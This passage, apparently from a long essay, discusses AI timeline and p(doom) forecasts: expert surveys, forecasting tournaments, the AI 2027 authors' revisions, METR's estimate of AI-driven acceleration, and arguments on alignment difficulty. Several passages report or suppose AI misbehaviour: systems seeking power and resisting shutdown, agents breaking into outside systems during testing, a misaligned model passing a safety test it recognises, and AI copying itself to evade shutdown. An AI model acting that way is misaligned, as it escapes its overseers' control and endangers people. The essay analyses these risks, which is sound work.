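| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be close to the date for tasks, and if anything earlier. Instead it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some may also have ignored the instruction to consider only what machines could do, and imagined employers actually replacing everyone.

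A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. One group named the years by which the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Another group estimated the chance of reaching the same milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34.

That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023, which got most of the attention. The drop was still real, because both rounds mixed the two wordings, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 answer. Its cause is less clear. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the rounds, but researchers changed their minds about AGI far more than about narrower tasks. For 32 such tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on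 average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

Turning thousands of answers into one date also takes several judgement calls, including how to draw a curve through each person's three answers and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2047, although two of the three think AGI probably won't arrive by then. Grace and colleagues averaged in this way. Using the middle researcher's curve instead would give a later date in this example.

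Expert forecasts also haven't moved steadily in one direction. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2060. Among the small group who had also answered the 2016 survey, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could have been chance. The 2023 date of 2047 was back inside the range that Müller and Bostrom had reported years earlier from a different group of experts.

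One more round took place in December 2024. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025, under the forum post *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace*, that the results should be out soon, and Todd had quoted them by October 2026. More than 1,000 researchers took part, and their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, compared with 2050 in the 2023 round. In September 2026, less than two years after the researchers answered, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move.

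### What happened to earlier forecasts

One bad miss could be luck, so it's better to look at many questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes the probabilities superforecasters and experts had given to four AI results that later happened.

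| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages were 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. All four results probably happened for the same reason, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts modestly, by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, you could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to one. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

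In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so forecasters weren't simply too cautious about technology. The median expert expected those machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

Individual participants beat educated members of the public by a wide margin, but they didn't beat a formula that continued the existing trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such a formula. Combining the participants' forecasts made them considerably more accurate, but they still didn't beat the formula. So for questions a few years ahead, extrapolation is a respectable method, and expert intuition adds little to it.

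Todd's own mistakes show why extrapolating trends is hard in practice. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he hadn't known whether to continue the faster trend or the older one, so his early forecasts often fell halfway between them. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, when at low scores it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both errors at the end of 2025.

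A good record on short-term forecasts doesn't show who is right about when AGI will arrive. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks AI that does well on tests will soon speed up AI research and the other doesn't. A forecaster's record on test scores can't settle that disagreement, though evidence about how fast the research is going might.

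### The AI 2027 authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors have publicly revised their dates more often than almost anyone, so they make a good test. They have also changed which event they are forecasting. The table shows Kokotajlo's own forecasts, except for the last row, which gives the view of everyone who wrote the November update.

| When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) | Median 2027 |
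| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028, most likely year 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good that the company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. The second milestone is harder to reach, so the dates have moved earlier since January by more than the last column shows.

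Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based the original scenario in *AI 2027* on trends, war games, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. The later dates at the turn of the year came from a new mathematical model, and were later mainly because the authors had come to expect AI to speed up AI research less before it could replace human programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then undid much of the change. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project was relying less on METR's task lengths and had added evidence from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their staff. The dates moved only slightly, and the authors felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

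METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared less than three months later. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, looked at internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

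Five days after that, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

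They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress gave the second half of 2027. Extrapolating people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does gave late 2027. These calculations rely on much the same evidence about a few companies, so their agreement means less than it seems to.

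The earliest date came from their own model. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and the median date among those was February 2027. This procedure is right if the model is basically sound, but those futures were the model's rare extremes, and a result that the model rated so unlikely is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose you were 90% sure the model was sound, and expected so large a speed-up 4% of the time if it was and 40% of the time if it wasn't. Seeing one should lower your confidence to 47%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and couldn't reach a firm conclusion. When they also required a smaller speed-up in May, the dates were later.

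Outsiders can do little to check the evidence behind this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The published data are uncertain too. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but reasonable changes to the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny notes that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, AI alone made scores rise about 1.3 times as fast. AP (2026) summed up the findings as Anthropic developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier.

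Other forecasters changed their estimates at about the same time. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected more revisions that followed the METR report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months. These revisions aren't independent evidence, because they all followed the same report. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

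### Good updating or little knowledge?

In a little over two years, the forecasts in the table above moved from 2027 to late 2029 and back to 2027. A sceptic could conclude that the forecasters don't know anything. Someone more sympathetic would answer that new evidence is supposed to change your mind, and that it would be more worrying if the dates had never moved. Both reactions are reasonable, because the dates alone can't distinguish good updating from noise.

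If someone's median date for AGI moves a year later over the course of a year, that doesn't show they made a mistake. If Leah thinks AGI has a steady 10% chance of arriving each year, she always gives even odds that it will arrive within about six and a half years. Her median date therefore moves a year later after every year without AGI, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

The direction of a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. A forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year should give an earlier date today. Many forecasters of AI test scores have done badly by this standard, because they repeatedly predicted slower progress than occurred. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also been wrong, but in both directions, so they do better on this measure.

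There is also an exact rule for how large the revisions should be on average. Suppose Omar gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. His probability will end up 0.7 higher if AGI arrives by then and 0.3 lower if it doesn't. The average square of that change is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If Omar is well calibrated and never overreacts, the squares of all his revisions will also add up to 0.21 on average. Now suppose he goes from 30% to 10%, then to 35%, 15% and 60%. The squares already add up to about 0.35. That could happen once by chance, but if it happens on question after question, he is mistaking noise for evidence.

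Nobody can run this test on the table, because its medians are for different events. Forecasters who want to be judged fairly could pick one event and one deadline, and publish their probability for it at every update. Medians can also make a change of mind look bigger than it is. In the distribution that Ord reproduced earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028. The middle of the authors' new range for nearly the same event is 50%. Evidence that is 2.7 times as likely if such AI arrives by the deadline as if it doesn't would justify moving from 27% to 50%.

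Finally, forecasters should revise their dates in response to events. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* compared his own dates with the authors', then looked at his numbers more carefully and partly retracted the comparison. "My views aren't that stable on reflection", he admitted. The world hadn't changed in between, so the difference showed how unstable his estimates were. It would be useful if more forecasters made the same forecast twice, a month apart, and published the difference.

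AI 2027 does fairly well here. In November its forecasters named their evidence, which concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The same question had led them, a year before, to predict later dates. But they had been too sure of themselves on this question, since they felt more confident in August and then saw a result to which their model had given a very low probability.

Their earlier predictions have a mixed record. A critic on Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, noted that by the authors' own scoring, overall progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace, but the speed-up from AI, arguably the most important item, was at only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Todd confirms this. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning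 around $65 billion. He considers it one of the more accurate forecasts overall. Then in November the authors calculated that the speed-up from AI was ahead of schedule too. Either AI began to help far more within months, or the earlier measurements were poor, in which case the new ones may be too.

This suggests that predicted AGI dates carry some information, mostly about the next few years. Somebody who followed the trends in 2025 had good reason to expect AI to be much better at mathematics and programming by the end of 2026. How long AGI would take after that depends on things no one has observed yet, such as whether research keeps accelerating once AI does most of it. Forecasters who agree about every measurement so far may therefore give dates as far apart as 2028 and 2045.

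### Putting a year in the title

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Alexander, one of the co-authors, explained that they kept 2027, although their median estimates were later, because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and would have been "annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which means about a one-in-five chance of things going that fast or faster.

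The most likely year and the median can differ. A forecaster might give AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2029. She could honestly write a scenario set in 2027 while thinking there is a 74% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year.

There is still a good case for having written AI 2027. Predictions are often too vague to check, so Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to be concrete. A detailed story has to be set in a particular year, and a date that close also gets people's attention. If the chance of superhuman AI by 2027 is even 10% and most officials have never considered it, they need to think about that year more than about a safer-sounding 2035. Because the scenario included dates, people could compare it with events and see that revenue ran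 ahead of it while other things fell behind.

The case against is that readers take a year in a title as the prediction, as many news outlets did. *My AI Predictions for 2027* called the scenario far too fast, and its author pictured himself gloating at Christmas 2027 about being right. One *AI 2027* author replied that they all expected it to take longer than 2027 too. The critic had read the scenario closely enough to write a long response, yet he still planned to celebrate an outcome that its authors thought more likely than not. Less careful readers are unlikely to do better, which makes the backlash that Ord fears more likely.

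In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note near the top of the website explaining that 2027 was the year they considered most likely and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They could easily have put that on the first page from the start, next to the probability they gave 2027. They could have kept the title and the attention, and far fewer people would have misread the forecast.

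Their November 2026 update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and this time 2027 is the year they actually expect. If 2028 begins without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development, that will count against them in a way it wouldn't have counted against the original scenario.

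## Whether anyone can predict how hard alignment is and how governments will act

Forecasters can extend trends in what AI can do, as AI 2027 does, but they have no similar trend for how governments will respond. Anyone who gives a p(doom) has to guess both that response and how hard it will be to align AI systems far more capable than today's.

### Political forecasts over long horizons

It is hard to find out how good long-range forecasts are. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed old forecasting exercises and learned little from them, because many of the forecasts were too vague to check and the forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

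Some of the best evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected from specialists and well-educated generalists in 1988 and 1997. The last of them could not be scored until 2022. He asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely various borders were to change. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the Brier scores below. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The last column is for a formula that gives every case the same probability, the rate at which such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

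| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Others | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists' errors on both nuclear weapons and borders were about two and a half times as large at 25 years as at 5. Nuclear specialists still did well at 25 years, giving an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else, and their advantage over the formula shrank from a third at 5 years to about an eighth at 25.

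AI policy looks more like borders than nuclear proliferation. A nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs equipment that outsiders can often detect, whereas a government can restrict an AI model in an afternoon. Tetlock also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a better chance of success. In his earlier work on forecasts up to five years ahead, experts had trouble beating simple base rates on policy changes, which would include a slowdown in AI. Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from their results, which come from only 47 forecasters and a fairly quiet period of history.

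They also asked about nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. People with a low p(doom) will likewise look a little better after every year without a catastrophe, whether or not they are right.

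### Washington in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave even odds that a government would restrict a model's initial release by 2030. Shortly afterward, the American government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's two most advanced models. The order fell outside the panel's question, which covered only initial releases.

This counts little against the experts. If they had spread their 50% evenly over 48 months, each month would have got about 1%, so any exact timing would have surprised them. Predicting whether governments would act was hard because forecasters have to guess in advance which tools governments will use. Even if they guess correctly, the action may not reduce the risk, because an order about who may use one model needn't slow down work on the next.

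What leaders say about extinction is a weak guide to what they will do, partly because they may restrict AI for other reasons, such as keeping it away from rivals. In September, reporters asked President Trump whether he was concerned that AI might lead to human extinction. He said he wasn't, and that he worried about losing the race with China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). In the same week, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI urged a slowdown, members of Congress proposed new rules and the European Commission called for global ones, while the US and China prepared for a summit. Someone relying only on Trump's answer would have given a government-led slowdown a very low chance, even though his administration had already restricted two of the most advanced models in the world.

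This uncertainty strongly affects p(doom). Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if governments slow AI development and 25% if they don't. Someone who gives a slowdown a 30% chance has a p(doom) of 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 25%, or 19%. Someone who gives it a 70% chance has a p(doom) of 11%. They agree completely about the technology, but a listener who hears only the two totals will probably assume they disagree about it.

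People can also agree on an overall probability but disagree about the probabilities behind it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of building a bomb. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of building one. Once it became clear that the regime would survive, the first forecaster would have moved to 90% and the second to 20%. (North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.) Similarly, two people who both give a 15% chance of AI catastrophe today could disagree widely within a week of a treaty on AI.

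### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of how a government will act can change what it predicts. In March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop the disease. Their warning helped persuade the government to act. Britain locked down a week later, and far fewer people died that year. Critics have held the figure against the modellers ever since, although it assumed no action.

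Something similar may have happened with AI. In its 2023 study of people who disagreed about the danger, the Forecasting Research Institute found that six of the eleven "concerned" participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Public warnings, some of which included a p(doom), probably drew some of that attention.

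A forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes what officials do. Suppose, as before, that the risk is 5% with a slowdown and 25% without one, and that officials respond to whatever p(doom) the leading forecasters publish. If the forecasters say 19%, the chance of a slowdown rises to 70% and the risk becomes 11%. If they say 11%, the chance of a slowdown falls to 30% and the risk becomes 19%. But if the officials' response changes steadily between those two points, the forecasters can say 15%, which leads to a 50% chance of a slowdown and a risk of 15%. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a pollster whose forecasts sway voters can find a forecast that remains correct after voters react to it. But the pollster has to know how voters will react, and nobody knows how officials would react to a published p(doom).

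Climate scientists had a related dispute in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. Much of that range came from scenarios for future emissions, whose writers had declined to say how likely any of them was. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that officials needed to know how likely the top of the range was, and that if the experts wouldn't tell them, people who knew less would guess.

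Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that social developments aren't like physical ones. Emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet, and what climate scientists publish may change those choices. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated all the scenarios as equally likely anyway, which gave them a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C.

In its next assessment, in 2007, the IPCC gave a separate range of warming for each of its main scenarios and still didn't say how likely the scenarios were. This avoided forecasting people's choices, but it also led to roughly the problem Schneider had predicted. Many researchers began to describe a later scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that this scenario had become unlikely.

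A p(doom) that assumes events continue on their present course could mislead people in the same way. Forecasters who give a separate risk for each course governments might take should therefore also roughly estimate how likely each course is, even if they don't much trust the estimate. Otherwise readers will take the highest risk as the forecast.

### Reading the evidence on alignment

Forecasting how hard alignment is should be easier in one respect, since publishing a forecast doesn't change the difficulty of the technical problem. But nobody can measure that difficulty directly until there are AI systems much more capable than people, and by then it may be too late to use the answer.

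Growiec and Prettner give several reasons to expect alignment to be hard. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Almost any open-ended goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, because doing so helps it achieve more of the goal (researchers call this instrumental convergence). People can't say exactly what they want, so they have to use imperfect measures of it, and a system that optimises such a measure strongly enough may do things they would hate. Training may also produce different goals from the ones its designers specified. Finally, if a system with the wrong goals takes control, nobody gets a second try. Growiec and Prettner add that human feedback, the main method of making today's chatbots behave, won't scale up to systems that could take control. If they are right, a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence that those systems can be aligned.

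Optimists mostly reject the claim about second tries. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that your own AI assistant will block other AI systems that try to manipulate you, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thought it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. The two men agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

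Koçak and colleagues compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from podcast guests. They found that the two sides mostly disagreed about the future and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of researchers, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. Still, if the two sides already accept the same facts, another fact may not do much to bring them together.

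In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems while OpenAI was testing them. Someone who thinks like LeCun can say that people caught the problem and can now build better containment, while someone who thinks like Yampolskiy can say that the agents did something nobody wanted, and that people could stop them only because the agents were still fairly weak.

Both readings are plausible, because an incident like this was likely either way. Suppose you first thought alignment was equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy. You would have given the incident a 90% chance of happening by now if it is very hard, and 60% if it is fairly easy, since companies in a hurry make mistakes even with manageable technology. The incident would then raise your estimate for "very hard" from 50% to 60%, a small change for such an alarming event. Good behaviour is ambiguous too, because a well-aligned system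 would pass a safety test, and so would a badly aligned one that recognised the test and had a reason to pass it.

Some people think this kind of ignorance should be expressed with something other than an ordinary probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might have one too, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. In one branch of mathematics, both numbers are kept, under the names Belief and Plausibility. An official who hears both can see how uncertain the estimate is, which she couldn't tell from a single figure of 5/12. But she still has to make a decision, and if it depends on whether the chance is above a half, she can't settle it with these two numbers, because one is below a half and the other is above.

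### Multiplying a chain of steps

Splitting a hard question into easier ones can help. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Hadshar lists the first four in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute.

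| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging results | 65% | 14% |
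| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's total was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. With six steps, moderate disagreements about each step change the total even more than they do with three. Six steps at 80% each give 0.8⁶, or 26%, but at 60% each they give less than 5%.

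Yudkowsky thinks people who make such lists usually get a figure that is far too low, and he calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver suggested about 50% for each, which comes to roughly 2%. Trump won, and Silver later admitted his mistake. According to Yudkowsky, people are reluctant to say 95% or 99% about any single step, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely. They also forget that the outcome may have causes that aren't on the list.

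They may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. By the time Trump had survived four stages, he would have proved a much stronger candidate than he had seemed in August. For AI, suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe needs three things to go wrong. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong if alignment is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. That averages to 60% for each, and multiplying the three averages gives 22%. But once one thing has gone wrong, alignment is probably hard, so the second has a 75% chance of going wrong, and if it does, the third has an 84% chance. The correct probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84, or 38%.

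Carlsmith estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, so he was at least trying to avoid this mistake. You can also test your own list of steps to catastrophe by writing a second list of everything that would have to go right to avoid it. If the probabilities on each list multiply to 5%, some of them are too low, because the two totals should add up to 100%.

People who don't split a story into steps can make the opposite mistake and overestimate its probability. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, which can't be right,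 because the second event can't happen without the first. Vivid detail can make an account of an AI takeover more convincing in the same way, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good defence against this.

A chained estimate is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing a final number. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's 5% is absurd can point to the 40% in the third row and explain why it is wrong.

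### Four months of argument

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued, before the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. A forecast about 2100, for example, can't be scored until then. So for distant questions, the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. They also offered prizes for good written explanations.

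The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams, read each other's reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI, which count any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
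|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Different AGI timelines explain only a little of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Many of the arguments were about what would happen after AGI arrived. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to use the resources needed to kill them. Others replied that it could use engineered diseases or technologies nobody has thought of. The teams also disagreed about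 whether governments would regulate AI well enough to keep it away from critical systems.

After four months, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

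Some participants gave more practical explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another would have liked calls in which people could question each other's assumptions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so many of the people who might have changed someone's mind had left before the end.

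Comparing the two groups' forecasting skill doesn't settle the matter. Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks, but nobody knows whether people with that skill are also more accurate about 2100. The superforecasters did better at predicting others' answers because they were good at predicting one another's, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions didn't tend toward any particular view of the long-run risks. The experts weren't a neutral sample, since about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

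The form of the question may affect estimates more than who answers it. In a separate survey, members of the public who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be less sensitive to this because they were more used to probabilities. One reader replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates enormously. If the AI experts' 3% estimate fell 100-fold, they would be telling governments about a risk of 1 in 3,300.

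### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Perhaps people who aren't worried just haven't come across the reasons for worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI professionals, mostly academics, how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with various statements about risk. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

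Respondents who knew AI safety research were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

That could be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so the survey doesn't show that other people doubt the risks because they haven't studied them. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also modest, at −0.23, which means that differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed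 replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

Field also ran a small experiment that counts against the explanation. Most participants read a short warning about AI or other technologies, and the rest read a short, ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. The reading took only a few minutes, so the result doesn't rule out that longer study would persuade them.

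The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study is a better test of whether longer study changes people's estimates. Eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts read and argued for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Yet their estimates of the risk changed little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned experts' from 25% to 20%. These figures are rough, with only eleven people on each side, but the sceptics' low estimates clearly can't be explained by their not having heard the arguments.

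### What keeps the two sides apart

The participants looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Better questions may exist, since McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed 24 people for *Conditional Trees* and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views. But most of this disagreement will probably remain after 2030.

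Much of the disagreement is about speed. Both groups thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But when they had to name a year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

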